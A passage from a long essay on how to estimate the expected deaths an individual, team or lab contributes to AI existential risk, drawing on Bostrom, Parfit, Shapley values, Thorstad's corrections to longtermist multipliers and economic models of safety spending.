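The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the danger over time, waiting may be better than either. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay, in years, is:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[x(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

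Here x is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is zero when the risk starts at 10%, about eight months when it starts at 20%, and more than nine years when it starts at 50%.

The formula overstates the harm of a short delay. A death rate of 1/40 implies about 208 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. That rate is a fair average over the remaining lifetimes of people now alive, but most of them are still too young to die at that rate. With a starting risk of 10%, waiting is better under the formula only if each year removes more than about 2.2 percentage points of risk. With today's actual death rate, the threshold would be about 0.6 percentage points.

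In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the actual system. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, an engineer who speeds up research today and a manager who delays a launch later could both be helping.

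Bostrom says his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote it in favor of acceleration anyway. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and ignores what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

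If people value a longer life less than Bostrom assumes, the break-even rate falls. Consent is a separate issue because it concerns who may take the gamble, so Haggstrom could demand it even if the calculation clearly supported launching.

### When the evidence does not settle the direction

Voters face the same problem. The $3,000 figure for a vote in a close state in 2008 holds only if the voter picked the better candidate. If voters are 51% likely to be right, and a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, a vote is worth $60, and if they are 49% likely to be right, it does $60 of harm.

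Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman argue in *Why Swing State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism*, as Liron and Enoch summarize it, that the less sure you are that your vote would change things for the better, the less confident you can be that it is worth casting, and that its expected value may even be negative. Freiman also argues that political judgment is little or no better than chance, according to a review of his book *Why It's OK to Ignore Politics*. A blog post, *It’s EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn’t EA* (2020), adds that effective altruists measure what charities achieve but often just assume how much better one candidate would be than another.

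In the voting argument, a greater chance of being decisive makes a good vote more valuable and a bad vote more harmful, so it gives no reason to vote one way rather than the other. Similarly, a contributor with real influence over AI has more reason to make sure their work lowers the risk, but the size of their influence isn't evidence of whether it does.

In *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis*, Chappell (2020) replies that voters don't need a precise estimate as long as they have some good reason to think one candidate is better, and he thinks many do. Their candidate might do unexpected harm but might equally do unexpected good, so if they are unbiased, these unknowns cancel out.

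Chappell takes the same view of a deeper problem that the philosopher James Lenman raised in 2000. Every act has effects that spread unpredictably for centuries. Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that Hitler will be among her descendants. He argued that if the unknown effects of our acts are much larger than the known ones, we are clueless about which acts have the best consequences. Chappell answers that when you have no special reason to expect the unknown effects to favor one option, they do not affect its expected value.

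Doug, a commenter on Chappell's post, argued that a good president may make a bad successor more likely, because American politics tends to swing back. He didn't know whether the backlash would outweigh the good, but saw no reason to assume that the two would cancel out. Chappell found this much more troubling than Brennan's objection, but he doubted that backlashes are generally as large as the changes that provoke them, since new social programs tend to last.

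In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, you have no more reason to expect good unforeseen effects than bad ones. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant centuries later, but so might not helping, so it is reasonable to treat the two chances as equal. In complex cluelessness, you have substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

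The AI contributor faces the complex kind of uncertainty. Safety research may prevent a disaster or make a dangerous product easier to sell, and these possibilities aren't symmetrical. Suppose you know from the evidence only that your work has somewhere between a 40% and a 60% chance of lowering the risk by ten microdooms, and otherwise raises it by ten. Your work would cause 16,600 expected deaths at 40% and save 16,600 expected lives at 60%. If the evidence gives you no reason to favor 50% over the other values, it also gives you no reason to favor an expected harm of zero.

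An undefined expected harm is different from an expected harm of zero. If the lab job and a job elsewhere were exactly equal, taking the lab job and donating enough of your salary to save one person from malaria would be the better choice. But most people who could not decide between two such jobs would still be unsure even with the extra life saved. This suggests that they do not regard the jobs as equal and have no single figure for the difference.

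Chappell would tell them to use their best judgment anyway, and people do have to choose. They can reasonably base a decision on a best guess of 50% that they raise the risk, but a guess based on weak evidence does not show that the harm is zero. The uncertainty is greatest for safety researchers at relatively careful labs. An engineer who only makes models more capable, at a lab that ignores its own safety tests, probably raises the risk under any reasonable odds.

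### Caution, information and self-interest

A contributor who doesn't know whether their work would raise or lower the risk should still try to find out. The researcher with a 51% chance of lowering the risk by ten microdooms, and a 49% chance of raising it by ten, lowers it by only 0.2 on average by taking the job. If the researcher could first learn whether the job would raise or lower the risk, and took it only if it would help, the average reduction would be 5.1. The information is worth 4.9 microdooms, or about 41,000 expected lives. Even evidence that was right only 60% of the time would increase the average reduction from 0.2 to 1.1.

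If no evidence is available, the case for caution is weaker. A gamble that lowers the risk by 0.2 microdooms on average changes the chance of extinction as much as a guaranteed reduction of 0.2. Someone who only wants to minimize expected deaths should therefore accept the gamble, however unsure they are whether it will raise or lower the risk. Refusing it requires another reason, such as a reluctance to act on guessed probabilities, or the view that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one.

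Self-interest is a more practical reason to be careful. If the honest figure is 49% and a good salary makes it look like 51%, the researcher will expect their work to save 1,700 lives when it actually causes 1,700 expected deaths. Hardly anyone can detect a bias of two percentage points in their own thinking. Haggstrom also worries about this bias in industry leaders. He thinks Amodei's intelligence doesn't protect him from motivated reasoning, and that glory and ambition probably tempt him more than money does.

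Carlsmith took several precautions against bias. He published his main views about AI before joining Anthropic, kept the right to write freely about most AI topics, and plans to live so that he would be comfortable quitting or seeing his shares lose value. He acknowledges that some distorting incentives remain. Ellen doubts that people can keep their judgment while working long hours among colleagues with the same employer and similar pay. Joining a lab is one of the best ways to learn what it is like, but it may also worsen the new employee's judgment.

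Mistakes would skew lab employees' views even if money and ambition had no influence. Suppose a certain kind of lab job has no effect on the risk, and people's estimates of its effect follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of five microdooms. If everyone who gets a favorable estimate takes such a job, they will believe, on average, that they are lowering the risk by four microdooms, while those who stay away will believe they would have raised it by four. A contributor should therefore give little weight to most colleagues' belief that their work helps, and the labs' critics should be just as cautious about agreement among themselves.

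## Why estimates for individuals, teams and labs do not simply add up

The estimates so far concern one contributor at a time. Even if every employee of a lab worked out their own risk shift correctly, the sum would not usually equal the lab's risk shift. It could be many times too large or too small.

### Parfit's trapped miners

Giving everyone a share of the total makes the estimates add up, and John Nolt did this with the harm from climate change. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls this the share-of-the-total view and lists it first among five mistakes he identifies. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, who can be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are ready to do so, and you could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you join, five rescuers save 100 miners, so your share is 20 lives, which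 is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so your joining saves no additional miners and the ten other people die.

A share can also be too low. Suppose only you and three others can reach the platform, and you could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the 100 miners is only 25. If you go elsewhere because 50 is more than 25, you save 50 people and all 100 miners die.

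Parfit instead compares what happens if you act with what happens if you don't. If four rescuers are all needed to save 100 miners, each rescuer saves 100 lives by this measure, and their contributions sum to 400. Parfit does not consider this an objection, because each rescuer saves the miners with the help of the others. A blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for the debater could each have changed the result, so each of the three is responsible for one whole victory.

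An AI contributor's risk shift is a difference of this kind, so it can be much larger or smaller than an equal share, as the difference was for the poisoners in the climate example.

### Two labs and three teams

Suppose labs A and B are building the same dangerous system. Either lab alone would create a 10% chance of extinction, and having both does not raise that chance. If A closes, B still creates the 10% risk, so A's risk shift is zero, and so is B's. Yet if both closed, the risk would fall by ten percentage points, which would save 830 million lives in expectation.

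Each lab's shift is zero only if the other lab is certain to carry on. If B has a one-in-ten chance of stopping anyway, closing A removes the whole risk in one case out of ten. A's shift is then one percentage point, or 83 million expected deaths. If A is just as likely to stop, B's shift is the same.

Now suppose a system needs three teams: one to design it, one to train it and one to build the tools that let it act. Together they create a 10% risk, but if any one of them quits, there is no risk. Each team's shift is ten percentage points, so the shifts sum to 30 points. In this case, doubt about whether the other teams will stay makes each team's shift smaller. If each of the other two has an independent one-in-ten chance of quitting, a team's shift is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1 points.

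The two labs resemble Parfit's example of two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes a difference, given what the other does, but Parfit says that both act wrongly because together they kill the victim. He defines the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, which excludes people who were not involved. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) distinguishes being part of the cause of an event from making a difference to whether it happens. A lab with a risk shift of zero could still be part of the cause of a disaster.

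### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total so that the parts always add up. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and note how much the risk changes when each one joins. The Shapley value averages this change over every possible order of joining:

Shapley value = average over all orders of (risk just after the contributor joins − risk just before)

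Labs A and B can join in two orders. Whichever joins first adds ten points and the other adds nothing, so each lab adds five points on average. The three teams can join in six orders, and only the last to join adds anything, because the risk requires all three. Each team comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 10 × 2/6, or about 3.3 points.

| | Two labs, either one enough | Three teams, all necessary |
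|---|---|---|
| Risk they create together | 10 points | 10 points |
| Risk shift of each, if the others are certain to continue | 0 | 10 points |
| Sum of the risk shifts | 0 | 30 points |
| Shapley value of each | 5 points | 3.3 points |
| Sum of the Shapley values | 10 points | 10 points |

The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit or blame after the fact. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines ten people who each copy an AI model and release it, when a single release is enough to do all the damage. None of them makes a difference, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, explain that it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the group's blame, swapping people's names doesn't affect the result, and someone who contributes more to every possible group never gets a smaller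 share.

Courts sometimes have to make a similar division. When several defendants are jointly and severally liable, the victim can recover the full damages from any one of them, who can then try to recover part of the money from the rest. The Shapley value suits that later division between wrongdoers, but it doesn't limit what each owes the victim. According to *Responsibility and blame*, a standard legal principle is that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

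The shares need not be equal. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have given one car an 80% chance of stopping and the other a 40% chance, and the crash would have been avoided if either had stopped. The Shapley values are 64 percentage points for the car with better brakes and 24 for the other. They sum to 88 because there would still have been a 12% chance of a crash if both had braked. But when one car will not brake, the decision about whether the other should brake depends on that car's full 80% or 40% chance of stopping, not on its Shapley value. Mu and Najib do not offer their method as a definition of moral responsibility.

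Shapley values are a poor guide to what happens if one contributor leaves. Each contributor is equally likely to come at any place in the order, so the method gives the expected risk shift if any number of the others, from none to all, were equally likely to take part. For lab A, that means a 50% chance that lab B is absent. If the real chance is 10%, A's departure lowers the risk by one point rather than five.

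The values also depend on who counts as one contributor, a problem Sempere (2020) describes in *Shapley Values II*. If two of the three necessary teams belong to the same lab, their values sum to 6.7 points. If that lab is counted as a single contributor, its value is five points, though nobody has done anything differently. The risk shift of the whole lab is ten points under either count.

Finally, the calculation needs an estimate of the risk for every possible combination of contributors. For twenty teams, that is more than a million estimates. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, reject the method as a way to judge aid charities because it takes far more information than anyone has. Nobody knows what the risk would be if only some of today's AI labs existed, either.

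### The risk shift of a whole lab

A single engineer can dismiss a one-in-a-million chance as too small to consider, but a frontier lab cannot plausibly do the same if it might shift the risk by a whole percentage point. A shift of one point means 83 million expected deaths, 10,000 times as many as in the running example. A lab could cause a shift that large by bringing dangerous AI forward by a year, on the earlier assumption about how much speed adds to the risk, or by being one of the two labs in the example above.

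A lab can still argue that its shift is zero, or that it lowers the risk. Anthropic made both arguments in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

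In the two-lab example, A's risk shift is ten points multiplied by the chance that B stops if A does, so it is zero only if B is certain to continue. That certainty is hard to justify because labs watch one another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, expects the new policy to affect what other companies do, and raises the concern that they will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If a lab's example can also encourage restraint, stopping would make its rivals more likely to stop. Raising the chance that B stops from 10% to 30% would raise A's shift from one point to three, or 249 million expected deaths.

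If B builds only because A does, A's decision shifts the risk by the full ten points and B's shifts it by zero. If each would stop as soon as the other did, either could remove the whole risk. So lab leaders who say they would gladly slow down if their rivals did are giving those rivals a reason to slow down first.

The argument that a careful lab lowers the risk needs a different assumption. Suppose B alone would create a 12% risk, which A's safety work reduces to 10%. If A closed and there were a one-in-ten chance that B would stop too, the risk would rise from 10% to 10.8%. By staying open, A would save about 66 million expected lives. The argument works in this example if B alone would create a risk above about 11.1%. Nobody can measure such a small difference between two labs, but a mistake about it could amount to tens of millions of expected lives.

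### What follows for the lab's employees

Suppose that a lab with 5,000 employees has a risk shift of one point, or 83 million expected deaths. An equal share would be 16,600 per employee. The easily replaced engineer in the earlier example causes 950, and the figures for 5,000 such engineers would sum to 4.75 million, less than 6% of the lab's total. But if the system depended on 20 specialists, each indispensable, each would cause the full 83 million, and their figures would sum to 1.66 billion.

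An employee therefore can't work out their own expected harm from the lab's, and the lab can't dismiss its harm just because each employee's is small. The 83 million deaths depend on whether the lab operates at all, which no ordinary worker decides alone, so they still count even if every worker is easy to replace.

The Shapley value assigns most of the harm to the lab in such a case. Sempere considers a job that produces 100 units of impact and has three equally qualified applicants. The organization gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.33. This seems a reasonable way to divide blame between an employer and interchangeable workers, except that the two unsuccessful applicants get as much as the one who took the job.

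### Walkouts and other joint decisions

If 300 researchers each estimate that resigning would save 950 expected lives, the total of 285,000 is not a good estimate of what would happen if they all resigned together, because a lab that can replace one researcher in a month may be unable to replace 300 in a year. If the walkout delayed dangerous AI by six months, and each year of delay reduced the risk by one percentage point, it would save 41.5 million expected lives, about 146 times as many.

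Côté and Steuwer illustrate the mistake with a farmer who needs to move a rock that takes two people to lift. One worker alone achieves nothing. If the farmer concludes that the next worker will achieve nothing either, she will never hire anyone. She should consider what two workers could do together.

A walkout can also achieve less than the sum of separate resignations. All 300 might join a rival as a team and continue the same work there, or the lab might keep only the staff who worry least about safety. An estimate for the walkout has to cover where the researchers go, how the lab and its rivals respond, and whether the government steps in, none of which appears in an estimate for one resignation.

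Individual estimates can also leave a group stuck with a worse outcome. In another example from Sempere, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Together they could fund a project worth 15 units, or each could fund a separate project worth ten. If each expects the other to fund the joint project, neither gains by switching alone, because that would replace 15 units with ten, but switching together would produce 20. Sempere recommends that each maximize their Shapley value, which is 7.5 for the joint project and ten for a separate one. Comparing the totals of 15 and 20 gives the same answer more directly. But if Bob has already paid for the joint project and can't get his money back, Alice should fund it too, because her $1,000 would then add 15 units instead of ten.

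Parfit says that in such cases, a person who does the best they can alone may still not have done what they ought. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade it to. That depends on how hard the group is to organize. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen who will destroy a lake's fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each is nearly certain that ten others will overfish, so none expects to make a difference. If the fishermen share no language and cannot coordinate, each deserves little blame. If they could easily agree on fines for overfishing, the group is quite blameworthy.

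Parfit suggests a conditional agreement, in which each person promises to act only if the others promise too. He warns that a large group will rarely be unanimous, but a pledge can set a lower threshold. Suppose that researchers agree to leave once 300 have signed. A signature is then decisive if exactly 299 others sign. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, signing saves 41,500 expected lives, about 44 times as many as resigning alone. If exactly 300 sign and leave, the walkout would have failed without any one of them. Adding up their separate effects would give more than 12 billion lives saved, in a world of 8.3 billion people.

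## How many lives to multiply by

The running example counts only the 8.3 billion people alive today. The multiplier is larger if we also count the people whom extinction would prevent from existing, and published estimates of this larger multiplier differ enormously.

The highest estimates come mostly from defenders of longtermism, the view that we should give heavy weight to how our actions affect the far future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴, though it also gives two lower estimates for skeptics. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates about 10³⁰. At the other extreme, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which humanity has only 20 to 30 billion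 births left.

| What counts as the loss | Size of the loss | Expected loss from a one-in-a-million shift |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8.3 billion lives | 8,300 lives |
| Their remaining years, at 40 each | 332 billion years | 332,000 years |
| Future people, if birth rates stay low (Geruso and Spears) | 20–30 billion lives | 20,000–30,000 lives |
| Future people, Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ lives | 100 million lives |
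| Future people, if a billion live on Earth for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ lives | 10 billion lives |
| Future people, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10²⁴ lives | 10¹⁸ lives |
| Future people, Newberry's overall estimate | 10³⁰ lives | 10²⁴ lives |
| Future people, if humanity fills the reachable universe with digital minds (Newberry) | 10⁵⁴ lives | 10⁴⁸ lives |
| Future people, at the limits of physics, with digital minds (Bostrom) | 10⁵⁸ lives | 10⁵² lives |

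The largest number of lives in the last column is about 10⁴⁸ times the smallest, although the contributor does the same work and changes the risk by the same amount in every row. The last two rows give the number of people who could exist in an extraordinarily successful future, not an average over all the ways the future might go. But someone who gave Newberry's largest future only a one-in-a-trillion chance would still multiply by 10⁴².

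### Where the large numbers come from

Newberry assumes that a humanity that never leaves Earth would last a million years, or 10,000 centuries, in line with other mammal species. He multiplies this by 11 billion lives per century, the population that the United Nations projected for 2100, and gets roughly 10¹⁴ lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper reaches the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century.

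Settling space would raise the total much further. The Sun puts out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so Newberry supposes the solar system could support about two billion times as many people. Over 25 million centuries, that comes to about 10²⁷ lives. There could be even more conscious computer programs, since Newberry assumes each would need only about 20 watts, as a human brain does.

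These possibilities dominate the average even for people who think them unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects ten billion people per century for a million years gives a 1% chance to a trillion people per century for 100 million years, their estimate is multiplied by 100.

Newberry also estimates the expected number of future lives for a skeptic who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the solar system and no chance of going further. He reports 10²⁸ lives, though the inputs he lists seem to multiply to about 10²³. Both figures are far larger than the 10¹⁴ for Earth alone.

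The Doomsday Argument is a statistical objection to all these figures. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so if 10¹⁴ more are to come, we are among the first 0.1% of all humans. Defenders of the argument say this would be a surprising coincidence, and conclude that far fewer people are probably still to come. Newberry replies that philosophers still dispute this reasoning, and that a rival principle cancels it exactly. According to that principle, the more people there are in total, the more likely you were to be one of them.

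### Whether preventing a life is a loss

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought that killing the last 1% would do far more harm than killing the first 99%. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates this by supposing that ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If the survivors of the smaller war took a thousand years to rebuild, just under 8 trillion years of human life would be lost. Extinction would mean losing about 10¹⁹ years, more than a million times as much.

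This treats a happy life that never begins as a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. On that view, killing the last 1% adds 83 million deaths to the earlier 8.2 billion, so the multiplier for extinction is again 8.3 billion.

Strict person-affecting views also have trouble ranking futures that contain different people. Large decisions change who meets whom, and so which children are born. On such a view, a policy that made everyone in 2200 miserable might harm nobody, if different people would have lived under any other policy. Greaves and MacAskill find it implausible that we cannot rank such futures. Under looser versions of the view, we match the people in one future with people in the other and compare how well they live, so the miserable future can still count as worse.

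One can also count future people but give them less weight the later they live. At a discount rate of 1% a year, ten billion lives per century, continuing forever, have the same weight as ten billion lives today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument, but reply that almost all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists only 38% favored a rate of zero.

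The large multipliers also depend on future lives being good. Pettigrew imagines a charity that works for a long happy future but sometimes brings about a long miserable one instead. Each donation raises the chance of both by a tiny amount, but raises the chance of the happy future three times as much. Donating has the higher expected value unless the miserable future would be more than three times as bad as the happy one would be good.

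But Pettigrew thinks that rational people may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as a birdwatcher might prefer seeing 49 new species for certain to an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Someone cautious enough about the risk of misery should then prefer extinction to a long future. Pettigrew expects many people to find this conclusion troubling, and he looks for ways to resist it. The conclusion is a bigger threat to the case for counting future people than to the case for counting people alive now, most of whom want to go on living.

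### Deaths, years of life and loss of control

One can also count the harm in years of life, as Broome did for greenhouse gas emissions. If people now alive have an average of 40 years left, the contributor's expected harm is 332,000 years of life. Saving about 4,700 children who would each live another 70 years would offset this harm. Counting years instead of deaths therefore changes a comparison with children's charities by less than a factor of two. The choice matters more if successful AI would greatly lengthen lives. If everyone would then live another 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, the contributor's expected harm is 11.6 million years of life.

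Some existential catastrophes would kill nobody. An AI system, or a dictator who controlled one, might permanently take power from everyone else, and a count of deaths leaves this out. If a contributor adds one microdoom of risk, but only a quarter of it is risk of extinction and the rest is risk of disempowerment without deaths, the expected deaths are about 2,100, not 8,300.

Including the disempowerment requires judging how bad it would be for each person. If it destroyed half the value of everyone's remaining life, it would add the equivalent of about 3,100 deaths. Reporting this figure separately is clearer, since these people would still be alive.

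In the long run, disempowerment could matter more than these figures suggest. Greaves and MacAskill note that an AI that had taken over might settle other star systems with an enormous workforce of other AIs, whose welfare could matter as much as ours. The future would hold a vast population with or without the takeover, so the loss would depend on how well that population lived. Even someone who sees no loss in preventing future people from existing might care about that. Thorstad leaves out such catastrophes and calculates only the loss from extinction.

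### Thorstad's three corrections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that future people matter as much as people alive today and that more happy people make the world better, but he thinks longtermists overestimate how many future people there will be.

He starts with Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That is true if the reduction applies to cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the next billion years. But people today mostly affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, and humanity could survive this century without lasting the ten million centuries in Bostrom's example. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

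Thorstad's next correction is for background risk, the danger that remains from other causes or in later centuries. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries after this one is:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

With a 20% risk per century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, a 64% chance of surviving the next two and a 51% chance of surviving the next three. Adding these chances over all future centuries gives 0.8 / 0.2, or four expected centuries. At ten billion lives per century, surviving this one adds an expected 40 billion future lives, 2,500 times fewer than 10¹⁴. The contributor's one-in-a-million shift then causes an expected loss of 40,000 future lives as well as 8,300 present ones. With a 1% risk per century, the sum is 99 centuries, and the expected loss is about a million future lives.

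A higher background risk therefore makes preventing any one catastrophe less valuable. People who argue that humanity faces many grave dangers may weaken their own case that the stakes are astronomical. They can avoid this by adopting what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

To show how much these corrections matter, Thorstad reworks an estimate for a $250 billion program to prevent biological catastrophes. In one version of the original estimate, the program saved a year of life for $18 to $50. Adding a 20% background risk raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the program lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

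The last correction is to population, because longtermists often multiply the number of people a place could support by the time humanity might last, but people may not have that many children. Global fertility fell from over five children per woman in 1965 to around 2.3 in 2022, and most developed countries have been well below two for decades. Geruso and Spears get their 20 to 30 billion future births by assuming that the rate settles at 1.66 and that there is no risk of extinction. Thorstad considers whether groups with large families could reverse the decline, but their birth rates are falling quickly too. Technology might also make it easier to raise children, though washing machines and disposable diapers did not stop the fall.

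Population growth also limits how fast humanity could spread through space. Christian Tarsney modeled settlement at a tenth of the speed of light and found that preventing extinction beats global health spending if the background risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the background risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

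### Replies to the corrections

In an online discussion of Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord objected to the title, which alludes to Parfit's chapter. Parfit criticized mistaken moral reasoning, such as giving each rescuer a share of the lives saved. Thorstad disputes assumptions about future risk and population, and would do the same multiplication as Bostrom if he accepted Bostrom's assumptions. Ord is right that these are modeling assumptions, but they can still be badly wrong.

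Ord's more important reply is that nobody knows what the risk will be in later centuries, and this uncertainty raises the expected number of future people. The nautilus has survived for about 500 million years. If humanity had a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long, that chance alone would add 1.25 million years to its expected lifespan. The people who prevent a catastrophe now only have to keep humanity alive long enough for others to have a chance of making later centuries safe.

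The same reasoning changes the four-century example. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million after this century. The expected number of further centuries is:

0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000

At ten billion lives per century, this again gives 10¹⁴ future lives. Fixing the risk at exactly 20% rules out the cases that contribute most to the average, as the coin model of voting does. But nobody has evidence comparable to polls for a 1% chance of near-perfect safety, and almost the whole answer depends on that chance.

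Ord agrees that if the risk stayed high, the benefit of preventing extinction soon would shrink from "overwhelming" to "large". But he considers it more contentious to assume that the risk will stay high. Another participant asked him why, and called this the central point of disagreement. Ord also accepts that much of the expected value comes from unlikely, extremely long futures, which may be a reason to doubt expected value itself.

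Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, also rejects Thorstad's conclusion and gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future could hold. Dividing a number that large by a few million or billion still leaves a great many lives. Thorstad's own table gives 4 × 10²⁵ expected lives if humanity fills the Milky Way, even with a 20% risk every century.

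That figure assumes a full galaxy from the start, which Thorstad allows in order to be generous to his opponents. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has only about a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting 10,000 years, and crossing the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take much longer than that. The largest multipliers therefore depend on a real chance of lasting safety as well as a large amount of space.

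### What people would pay to avoid the risk

Economists can price the risk to people alive today without deciding what future generations are worth. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that rate, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10 to each person, so the contributor in the running example imposes a cost of about $3.4 billion on some 340 million Americans. People in poorer countries would pay less for the same safety because they have less money, so this price is a poor measure of how much their lives matter.

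Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same $10 million to ask what a society that cared only about its own members should spend. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person. The best level of spending satisfies:

safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 times a year's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk, safety spending should be about 1.8% of consumption.

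Jones's main model assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back activity to avoid Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

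These percentages depend on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured. If it were a fifth as effective as the main model assumes, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the work "admirably bold" but stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs. Jones makes a good case that present lives alone could justify very large spending, but a much weaker case for any particular budget.

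Shulman and Thornley agree that governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes, and that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to show this. They think the longtermist argument goes too far for a democratic government, because it implies that the government should reduce the risk even if the present generation has to make extreme sacrifices.

Leaving out future people can still change which work looks best. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that spending would save one life per dollar. If only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, and the catastrophe would kill them all, saving a life costs about $12,000, three times the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill give for malaria nets. Adding Thorstad's 40 billion future lives lowers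 the cost to about $2,100, which makes AI safety a better choice than malaria nets again.

The contributor's 8,300 expected deaths do not depend on any of these estimates of the future. Someone who rejects longtermism, accepts all of Thorstad's corrections and gives no weight to people not yet born would get the same number. The figure would fall below one death, with everyone alive still counted, only if the contributor's effect on the risk of extinction were smaller than about 1 in 8.3 billion.

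## When small probabilities should stop counting

A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.3 billion people is as bad as 8,300 certain deaths only if tiny probabilities should count in full. Most people accept some reasoning of this kind. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives the example of Kayla, who has a minor cough that is probably an allergy but might be COVID-19. She skips her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather, although she is very probably disappointing her mother for nothing.

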